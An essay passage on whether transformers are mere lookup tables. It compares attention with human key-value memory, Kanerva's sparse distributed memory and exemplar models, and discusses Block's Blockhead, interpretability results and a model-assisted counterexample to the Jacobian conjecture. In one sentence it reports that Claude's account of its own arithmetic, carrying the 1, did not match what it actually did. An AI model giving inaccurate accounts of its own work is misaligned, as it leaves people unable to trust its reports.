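According to the encoding specificity principle, which the psychologists Tulving and Thomson proposed in 1973, a cue helps a person retrieve a memory to the extent that it overlaps with what they encoded when forming the memory. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) uses this principle to interpret how attention matches queries with keys.

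Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, argue that the brain also separates keys from values. They compare this to a book, where the index lists where to find a subject and the text contains the information about it. The separation is useful because keys need to be easy to tell apart, while values need to preserve the content.

Some evidence suggests that people forget mainly because they can't find a memory, rather than because it is gone. In experiments by Richard Shiffrin, people studied a series of word lists and then had to recall the list before the latest one. Their success depended on the length of the list they were recalling, but not on the length of the latest list. If new words pushed out old ones, a longer latest list should have made recall worse. In another study, people learned a location for each of a set of words. As time passed, they became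 less likely to recall a location at all, but the locations they did recall were as precise as before.

People can also tell that they know something without being able to say it. When they can't answer a question, they can predict fairly well whether they would recognise the answer, and it takes them less time to judge whether a question is answerable than to answer it. Making the words of a question more familiar strengthens the feeling of knowing without improving recall. Gershman and colleagues suggest that in these cases the question matches a key but the value isn't retrieved. Retrieving a small part of the answer might produce a similar feeling, so this evidence supports retrieval by matching more strongly than it supports separate keys.

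### Keys in the hippocampus, values in the cortex

Gershman and colleagues propose that the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores the keys and the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, stores the values. Their proposal resembles an older theory in which the hippocampus works as an index.

In one experiment, researchers trained rats to expect a shock in one place. A day later, the rats froze there but not in a different place. After a week, they froze in both. Briefly returning them to the original place made them freeze only there again, but this didn't work in rats with a damaged hippocampus. This fits the idea that the hippocampus uses a specific cue to find a specific memory.

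Chickadees, small birds that hide food, provide more direct evidence. *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus enables efficient memory binding* (Fang, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings that Chettih and colleagues made while the birds hid sunflower seeds. Each time a bird hid a seed, a few neurons in its hippocampus fired in a pattern unique to that event. These "barcodes" were unrelated even for neighbouring sites, and the same barcode reappeared when the bird came back for the seed. But the neurons that produced barcodes also responded to the bird's location, so the same cells carried both the index and part of the content, unlike a store that keeps keys and values in separate places.

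Smulders and Cheng (2025) point out in *What is the nature of cache memory in Parids?* that the barcode reappears in the recordings only after the bird has reached the site. The bird may therefore not remember the seed until it sees the hiding place, though they note that the analysis could have missed earlier activity. This possibility doesn't weaken the first premise, because recall triggered by a cue is still retrieval by content.

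*Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans* reports recordings from 30 participants. Some neurons responded to a particular combination of elements in an episode rather than to any single element, and the researchers found such neurons only in the hippocampus.

These findings are data, but the division into keys and values is an interpretation of them. Gershman and colleagues also present simulations, which show what such a memory could do but aren't evidence that brains work this way. One simulation is a simpler version of the forgetting experiment by Irie and colleagues. When a small network that could tell 0s from 1s went on to learn about clothing, its accuracy on digits fell from about 99% to about 9%. The researchers then strengthened the entries for digits in the list of training examples, and the network could recognise digits again without more training. This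 illustrates how a memory could survive but be out of reach. Gershman and colleagues call the connections they draw "speculative".

*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026) models recall as more like reconstructing an event than fetching a value. In the model, the hippocampus stores the gist of an event and the details that the cortex would not have predicted, and the cortex fills in the rest. This would explain why people's memories drift towards what they expect. The model uses a language model for the cortex and, for the hippocampus, a modern Hopfield network, whose update rule is nearly the attention formula. Its success shows that such components can imitate human memory, but its resemblance to a transformer was built in by design.

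### A model of memory that approximates attention

In 1988, Pentti Kanerva published a theory of memory called sparse distributed memory. He designed it to respect some known facts about neurons, long before anyone had built a transformer. It works like this:

1. Each neuron has a fixed address, a string of zeros and ones. There are far fewer neurons than possible addresses, which is why the memory is "sparse".
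2. To store an item, the memory adds the item's content to every neuron whose address differs from the item's address in at most d digits.
3. To answer a query, it adds up the contents of every neuron within d digits of the query and takes the majority value for each digit of the result.

An item counts for more if its address is close to the query, because more of the neurons that stored it are also within reach of the query. To see how quickly an item's influence falls with distance, suppose addresses have 10 digits, d is 3, and each of the 1,024 possible addresses has a neuron.

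| Digits in which the query and the item's address differ | Neurons they share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 176 |
| 2 | 92 |
| 4 | 50 |
| 6 | 20 |
| 8 | 0 |

At first the number falls by nearly half for every two extra digits, which is close to exponential decay. Softmax also uses exponential weights. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) shows that the two calculations give nearly the same result if all queries and keys have the same length and the softmax has a suitable scaling factor, β. The weights come from counting the neurons within reach, so no neuron has to calculate an exponential.

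In translation models that fix the lengths of queries and keys, the attention heads learned values of β between 10 and 25. These lie between the value that is best for noisy queries and the values that are best for exact ones. Rougher estimates for GPT-2 largely agreed. However, these best values are for random patterns, and a transformer's patterns are far from random.

Kanerva's memory also fits the wiring of the cerebellum, a part of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Its granule cells could detect whether an input is close to their addresses, and its Purkinje cells could add up what is stored. The theory doesn't explain how Purkinje cells store time intervals, or where some of the inputs come from.

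One proposal puts an attention-like memory in the cerebellum, and another puts it in the hippocampus and neocortex. Gershman and colleagues also describe a third, in which brain cells called astrocytes help to compute attention. Because the same formula fits such different circuits, we can't tell from the fit which of them uses it, if any does.

In memory experiments, people who have just recalled one word from a list often go on to recall a word that was next to it. The contextual maintenance and retrieval model explains this by supposing that each recalled word brings back the context in which the person learned it, which then cues the next word. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, found that induction heads, which look up what followed the current token the last time it appeared, closely resemble this model in both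 behavior and mechanism. Salvatore and Zhang (2025), in *Sequence-to-sequence models with attention mechanistically map to the architecture of human memory*, found corresponding mechanisms in an older kind of translation network, which engineers had designed to translate well rather than to imitate human memory.

### Sorting new things by remembered examples

People also seem to use stored examples when they make judgements about something new. In Robert Nosofsky's exemplar model, someone decides whether an animal is a bird by comparing it with remembered sparrows, robins and ostriches, without needing a definition. The model's formula has almost the same form as attention's:

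$$P(J\mid i)=\frac{\sum_{j\in J}N_j\,e^{-D_{ij}}}{\sum_{j}N_j\,e^{-D_{ij}}},\qquad \text{attention}=\frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}\,v_j}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}}$$

The left side is the probability of putting the new item i in category J. D is the distance between i and a remembered item, and N is how often the person has seen that remembered item. If we give each example in the category a value of 1 and all others a value of 0, attention also adds up the similarities within the category and divides by the total for all examples. The main difference is that Nosofsky measures similarity by distance, while attention uses a dot product.

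In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Nosofsky applied the model to a 1977 experiment in which participants learned to assign descriptions of people to two clubs. Each description gave a person's age, education and marital status, coded here as three digits. Descriptions with more 1s than 2s belonged to Club 1, and those with more 2s to Club 2. The participants never studied 111, the most typical member of Club 1, but they classified it more confidently than any example they had studied. They were also much less sure that they had seen it before. Other psychologists concluded that people must store an abstract summary of each club as well as the examples.

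A simplified version of Nosofsky's calculation shows that the examples may be enough. Suppose someone remembers only 112, 121 and 211 from Club 1 and 221, 212 and 122 from Club 2, each seen equally often. Nosofsky used a distance of 2.12 for each digit that differs, so an example that differs in one digit has a similarity of 0.12.

| Description | Similarity to Club 1 | Similarity to Club 2 | Probability of Club 1 | Total similarity |
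|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 (studied) | 1.03 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| 111 (new) | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.40 |

The new description is more clearly in Club 1 but much less familiar overall, as in the experiment. With the full set of examples, the rank correlation between the model's predictions and people's ratings was 0.95 for classification and 0.94 for recognition.

Despite this success, people may also store summaries or rules. Psychologists still test exemplar models against prototype models, which compare a new item with one typical member of each category, and Nosofsky accepts that people can use other strategies to recognise things. Similarity also depends on context. According to *The generalized context model* (2012), a person and a mannequin are much alike when we think about shape, but not when we think about what is alive. *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category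 Learning Task* uses a version of Nosofsky's model that accounts for this by weighting each feature separately, much as an attention head's projections determine which differences matter.

If the exemplar model is right even some of the time, people make some sensible judgements by averaging over stored cases, and few of us would deny that this is thinking.

### From working it out to remembering

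In Gordon Logan's instance theory, practice can replace working out an answer with recalling it. People first perform a task by following a procedure, and each attempt leaves a memory of that particular case. They stop using the procedure once recall is reliably faster, according to the summary in *Procedural or declarative deficit in adults with developmental dyslexia?*.

Logan's theory predicts that much of the improvement will disappear when the items change. *Ability to Consolidate Instances as a Proxy for the Association Among Reading, Spelling, and Math Learning Skill* tested this with 137 children, who repeated a pencil-and-paper task twenty times. They became faster along the curve the theory predicts. With new items they slowed down almost to their original speed, so most of what they had gained was memory for particular items.

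People do arithmetic using both memory and calculation. *Testing the Specificity of Predictors of Reading, Spelling and Maths* describes how children first work out 3 × 8 and later remember that it is 24. Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to work out 17 × 24. They might multiply 17 by 20 to get 340 and by 4 to get 68, then add the two to get 408. Each step uses remembered facts, such as 4 × 7 = 28, that also help with many other problems.

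An adult's memory for single-digit products is close to a lookup table, with one stored answer for each problem. Adults still count as able to multiply because they can also choose the right facts and combine them. Someone who had memorised the products up to 9 × 9 but could not combine them would be unable to answer 17 × 24. Language models also combine stored pieces when they add, as with the heuristic neurons in Llama, although they may combine them quite differently.

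### What if people worked like Blockhead?

The second premise says that people aren't lookup tables. Block considered what would follow if people did process information just as his machine does, and admitted that he wasn't sure what he would say. One possibility is that "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human heads. In that case he would have to accept that his machine was intelligent.

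But Block thought this "what if" question had little force. He compared it to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist has to agree that God would then exist, but can still be an atheist. Likewise, Block could accept what would follow if people were like his machine and still deny that they are. His position therefore depends on an empirical claim about people, which he was happy to make.

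Block gave two reasons for thinking that people do not work like Blockhead. First, readers of his paper could easily think of replies to his arguments. If they worked like Blockhead, someone would have had to write down his words and their replies long ago and put them into the readers' brains, which he called "patent nonsense". Second, he said that research in cognitive psychology, though crude, counted overwhelmingly against the idea. He accepted that our thinking may be more mechanical than some people like to believe, but saw a vast gap between that and searching a list of conversations.

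The argument from size supports him. Gershman and colleagues cite estimates that the human brain can store between 10^7 and 10^15 bits. At four bits per token, even the highest estimate leaves room to list a next token for every likely text only up to a length of eleven tokens, and people have longer conversations than that.

Block also described a person who would be like his machine. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man with an extraordinary memory. Block imagined giving someone with such a memory, but little intelligence, a complete set of strings written by brilliant philosophers. That person could carry on a brilliant philosophical conversation, but the brilliance would belong to the philosophers. Block therefore applies the same standard to people and machines. He objects to a performance that relies entirely on recall, not to memory itself.

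### Differences between brains and transformers

The parity argument would fail if human retrieval differed from a transformer's in a way that explained why the transformer is a lookup table and the person is not. One possible difference is that people keep learning while they think and talk, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Al Mubasher and Awad add that large networks still learn mainly by backpropagation or similar methods, rather than by the local changes at synapses that neuroscientists study in brains.

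Attention creates new keys and values during a conversation, so a model can use a name it has just read, but this doesn't change the model's weights. In Spens and Burgess's model of the brain, by contrast, the hippocampus replays recent events and the cortex learns from them. This difference doesn't determine whether a system thinks or only looks up answers. Block imagines a version of his machine whose programmers keep adding strings while it runs, and he still denies that it is intelligent. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* notes that people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides have severe difficulty remembering new events. We don't conclude that they have stopped thinking, though they can still learn in some other ways.

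People can also check what they recall. Someone who remembers 7 × 8 as 54 may notice that the answer should be 7 more than 49 and correct it. Blockhead can't do this, and neither can a single attention head. But the person checks one memory against another, so checking is partly retrieval. A model that writes out its working can also compare one line with another, although it may do so less reliably than a careful person, and its explanations may not match what it did, as when Claude described carrying the 1. A model that could never correct itself would lack something important to thinking, but the fault would be in how it used its memories rather than in retrieving them by content.

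A third difficulty is that systems can be alike at one level of description but different at every other. *Brain-AI convergence* finds that transformers and the neocortex are alike mainly at the level of algorithms. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners in Creative Thinking Research* calls the comparison between attention and human association "heuristic". Attention is a fixed calculation over a limited text, whereas activity in human memory feeds back on itself, varies randomly, and depends on chemicals that change how neurons respond. Even if the hippocampus does something like attention, *The neuroscience of transformers* suggests that it uses a loop of several regions rather than a stack of similar layers.

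Only the level of algorithms matters for the parity argument, which answers the suspicion that matching cues with stored items is too simple a process to be part of thinking. If people's thinking includes that process, the suspicion is wrong, whether cells or chips carry it out. A critic could still argue that feedback, randomness or brain chemistry is essential to thought, but that would be a new objection that needs its own defence.

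By the same reasoning, parity with human memory retrieval is not evidence that transformers think, though it does remove one reason for denying that they do. A search engine also finds pages by their content, and Hopfield's small network recalled patterns the same way. If this kind of retrieval were enough for thought, both would be thinking.

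## Does a machine made of lookup-like parts count as a lookup table?

Someone who accepts that people retrieve memories by their content can still object that people do other things too, whereas a transformer does nothing else. We can set out this objection as an argument:

1. A machine that only looks up its answers doesn't think.
2. Attention layers and feed-forward layers look things up.
3. A transformer consists of nothing but these layers.
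4. So a transformer only looks up its answers and doesn't think.

Each premise has some support. Blockhead converses perfectly by looking up replies, and according to Millière and Buckner, philosophers generally agree that it would not be intelligent. Attention retrieves values by matching queries with keys, and we can write any feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values. The rest of the network mostly adds up what these layers produce. A defender of the argument can also ask where thinking would occur if every layer only retrieves, since adding more such layers seems to give us only more retrieval.

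### Two meanings of "look up"

The argument works only if "look up" means the same thing throughout. Blockhead looks up a finished reply. A feed-forward layer looks things up in a much weaker sense, since hundreds of partly matching neurons each add a little to a vector that later layers use as input.

No single meaning of "look up" makes it convincing both that a machine that only looks up its answers doesn't think and that a transformer only looks things up. Block gives good reasons to believe the first claim if looking up means what Blockhead does, which is to retrieve replies that someone composed beforehand. But most layers of a transformer don't look anything up in that sense. If we broaden the meaning to cover what the layers do, they do look things up, but Block's reasons no longer apply, because they concern only replies composed beforehand. People also retrieve by content, and they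 aren't lookup tables.

### From the parts to the whole

The conclusion also assumes that the whole machine shares a property of its parts. That assumption holds for some properties but not others. A wall of red bricks is red, but a wall of light bricks can be heavy.

A machine made of parts that look up answers doesn't necessarily look up its own. When binary addition is done with the eight-row table, every step is strictly a lookup, but the sum of two 20-digit numbers isn't stored anywhere. Engineers can also build a working processor from small lookup cells. If a machine made of lookups could only look up its answers, then no program on such a processor could do anything else, even a detailed simulation of a brain. A critic might accept that no computer program could ever think, but would then need a reason unrelated to lookup tables.

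The premise that a transformer is "nothing but these layers" also leaves out the weights the layers learn in training. An untrained transformer has the same layers as a trained one but produces gibberish, so we can't determine what a model does from a list of its parts.

### The redescription fallacy

In 2024, Millière and Buckner named a related mistake the "redescription fallacy". Critics commit it when they argue that a system can't have some mental capacity because its operations are just statistical calculations, or just next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is just a collection of hammers striking strings. The description may be accurate, but the critic still has to show that no system fitting that description could have the capacity.

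In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner apply the point to training. The goal that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does, so it doesn't follow that a model trained to predict tokens can only predict tokens. Critics who infer this also ignore the later training that gives chatbots other goals.

"It only does lookups" is another description of this kind. But exposing the fallacy doesn't show that a model thinks. In the second part of their 2024 work, Millière and Buckner argue that we have to study the mechanisms of trained models, and that finding information inside a model isn't enough, because the model may not use it. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a person with a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. Researchers therefore need to change the information inside a model and see whether its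 behaviour changes accordingly.

### Interpolating between remembered cases

A more careful sceptic can avoid both faults in the argument by talking about the model's answers instead of its layers. On this view, which Millière and Buckner take seriously, a model interpolates between cases it has memorised, so it does well on problems that resemble its training examples and fails on problems that don't.

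The evidence is mixed on whether language models can go beyond the wording they were trained on. In 2023, GPT-3 matched nine-year-olds on standard stories that test whether a child understands that other people can have false beliefs. But minor changes to the stories made language models do much worse, so they may have relied on familiar wording. Those models are now old. Millière and Buckner, however, cite models trained only on text in which every verb stood next to its subject. These models still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words came between them.

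The charge is also hard to test, because whether a new case lies between old ones depends on what counts as similar. In the network that adds numbers as angles on a clock face, every sum is a rotation, so a pair missing from the training data is still close to pairs that were in it. We could call this interpolation, but the network has also learned how to add. The charge is a serious objection only if the sceptic says in advance which kind of similarity supposedly limits the model.

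Even if a transformer does count as a lookup table, that may not rule out intelligence. Millière and Buckner point out that many empiricist philosophers, in the tradition of David Hume, have thought that flexibly copying abstract patterns from experience could be the basis of rational thought.

### Grades of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use experiments on models' internals to argue that some models understand some things. They treat understanding as a grasp of how things are connected and distinguish three grades of it.

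"Conceptual understanding" connects different descriptions of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that activated on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

"State-of-the-world understanding" connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Players turn over each other's discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on a square. The researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data, and the model still predicted legal moves in those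 games. Simple classifiers could read the state of each square from the model's internal vectors. When researchers changed the internal record of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board, which shows that, unlike the pond, it was using the information.

"Principled understanding" replaces a collection of facts with the rule behind them. The example is a network that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. At first it memorised its training sums, so it got all of them right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the same data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The training method penalised large weights, which favoured a single compact mechanism over many memorised answers, and further training removed what the network had memorised.

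This last case is especially damaging to the argument from parts. The network had the same layers throughout, but it began by working much like a table and ended with a general method. If the same lookup-like parts can produce either result, then having such parts doesn't determine whether a network works like a table or uses a general method.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a large language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some of which simply recall memorised text as Blockhead does. They don't conclude that language models generally understand what they write. For example, researchers found a circuit that correctly judges whether a syllogism is valid, but other mechanisms can outweigh it. Models are less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than one that all apples are fruits. Othello-GPT is a mixture too. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have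 a Mind?*, cite evidence that it uses thousands of narrow rules, rather than a few simple principles, to get from board positions to moves.

### A process that is neither a table nor intelligent

In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, the philosopher Grzankowski (2024) agrees that we must look at inner mechanisms to decide the matter. He was responding to Microsoft researchers who had concluded from GPT-4's answers that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child passes a psychological test, we know that the child's brain is much like an adult's, so we can reasonably explain the child's success the way we would explain an adult's. We have no such knowledge about a language model, so the same answers are weaker evidence.

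Grzankowski thinks that Blockhead isn't flexible and that the meaning of the words makes no difference to how it handles them. A system could be flexible without being sensitive to meaning. He borrows the example of an octopus that taps an undersea cable, learns the statistical patterns in two people's English messages, and starts answering them. The octopus doesn't follow a script, but he doubts that it understands English.

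Grzankowski's real example comes from GPT-2 small. In the prompt, John and Mary go shopping and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, but the text stops before the recipient's name. The model continues with "Mary". Researchers traced this to three groups of attention heads. One group detects that "John" has appeared twice, another turns attention away from the repeated name, and the last copies the remaining name. The procedure works for other names, so it isn't a table of sentences. But Grzankowski calls it "a dumb process", and it uses no information about giving or about how rarely people give things to themselves.

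Grzankowski uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of representation to explain what would be better than lookup. On this account, an internal state represents something if it reliably indicates that thing and the system has come to use it for that reason. A thermostat's metal strip qualifies only because an engineer put it there to respond to temperature. An animal that learns to reach when it sees fruit has such a state without a designer, and Grzankowski thinks training could produce one in a neural network. If the findings about Othello-GPT hold up, he says, it is doing something "much more exciting than mere lookup", though he does not go as far as calling it an intelligent player.

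His verdicts rest partly on intuition, because he gives no complete definition of intelligence. The verdict on GPT-2 small also covers only one task in a 117-million-parameter model, and a larger model may complete the same sentence differently.

### Pattern matching with programs

Some sceptics accept that models compute but deny that they reason. Beckmann and Queloz cite the AI researcher François Chollet, who wrote in 2024 that there is a "continuous spectrum" between reusing learned "program templates" and actual reasoning. A template is a general procedure with gaps to fill, such as a method for adding any two numbers on a clock. Unlike Blockhead, a machine full of templates can handle inputs that nobody has listed. But choosing a familiar template and filling it in is still a kind of pattern matching. On this view, real intelligence is the ability to work out a new procedure when none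 of the old ones fits.

Chollet designed a test of this ability, in which each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule, for instance that blue squares fall until they hit a red one, and apply it to a new grid. Beckmann and Queloz accept that language models found such puzzles harder than people do, but argue that a rule learned in training can still be a form of understanding. They point out that psychologists also distinguish acquired knowledge and skills from the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Both sides agree that the model isn't a table, but they disagree about how much credit a learned procedure deserves.

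### Whose answer is a new counterexample?

Block had another reason for denying that Blockhead was intelligent: its programmers had thought of all its clever replies. We can apply this test to each of a language model's answers separately. J. K. Rowling gets the credit when Llama recites *Harry Potter*, but no earlier author does when a model produces mathematics that nobody had written down.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant is calculated from its rates of change. Wherever the determinant is nonzero, the map sends nearby points to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the first. No two points, however far apart, could then have the same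 result.

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found using the company's language model Fable 5, as reported in Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. The mathematician Terence Tao discusses it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With x, y and z for the three inputs, the map has these outputs:

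$$\begin{aligned}&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\&y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\&2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{aligned}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the result with a computer proof system in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

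No one had thought of the answer beforehand, so nobody at Anthropic had the role of Block's programmer Jones. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) reports asking Claude about the conjecture a couple of days after the discovery. Claude replied that no counterexample was known. We would expect this reply if the answer wasn't in the training text, though Cook may have used a different version of the model.

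People still deserve some of the credit. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work that led to the map. The model also learned from text written by generations of mathematicians. But Block granted that if designers give a machine general ways of solving problems, what the machine does with them is its own achievement.

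### Could search and recombination be enough?

A sceptic can reply that the model may just have tried combinations of known ideas until one worked. Some of the evidence fits this. Checking a candidate is quick, so a system could try many that fail. Tao also explains the map using familiar ingredients. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Most cubics have three different linear factors, any of which could have been the original one, so three different starting pairs give the same product. But if the linear polynomial shares no root with the quadratic, and we fix their scale, no other pair nearby gives the same product. Restricting this operation to a well-chosen three-dimensional slice gives the counterexample.

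Blind search is very unlikely to have found the map. It has degree seven, so its determinant could have had more than a thousand non-constant terms, all of which had to cancel, and three general polynomials of that degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust. A guided search is more plausible. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show in *Jacobian Conjecture* that some simple properties explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but they couldn't explain the coefficients. Tao explains why the map works but not how Fable arrived at it, so finding it may have taken a lot of trial and error.

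Even so, the reply doesn't rescue the lookup view. A search produces candidates that nobody stored, and new human mathematics also combines old ideas. The reply works better against the claim that the discovery proves thought. The chess computer Deep Blue found excellent moves by searching, and Grzankowski notes that we don't consider it intelligent.

### Not a table, rich processing, and thinking

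A system that isn't a lookup table may still lack rich processing in Block's sense, which he loosely tied to abstract principles of problem solving and learning. A pocket calculator and the attention heads that find "Mary" aren't tables, but both follow very simple procedures. The Othello and clock-addition networks have a better claim to some richness within their narrow domains. Fable's discovery may suggest much more, but inferring rich processing from an impressive answer alone would be judging a machine by its behaviour, which Block warned against.

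Rich processing might not be enough for thinking either. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they argue that beliefs and desires also require stable tendencies to act, and they leave open whether the models have them. Coding agents provide some evidence of such tendencies, since they make plans, test their work and change course when something fails. However, their goals come from the user's instructions, they start each session without memories of earlier ones, and a slightly different prompt can make a model behave quite differently.

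Buckner and Millière argued that language models are more than Blockheads. In a paper of his own, Buckner takes a more negative but compatible view. He thinks deep learning can teach us a lot about human cognition, but considers speculation about the intelligence or rationality of language models themselves "misplaced".
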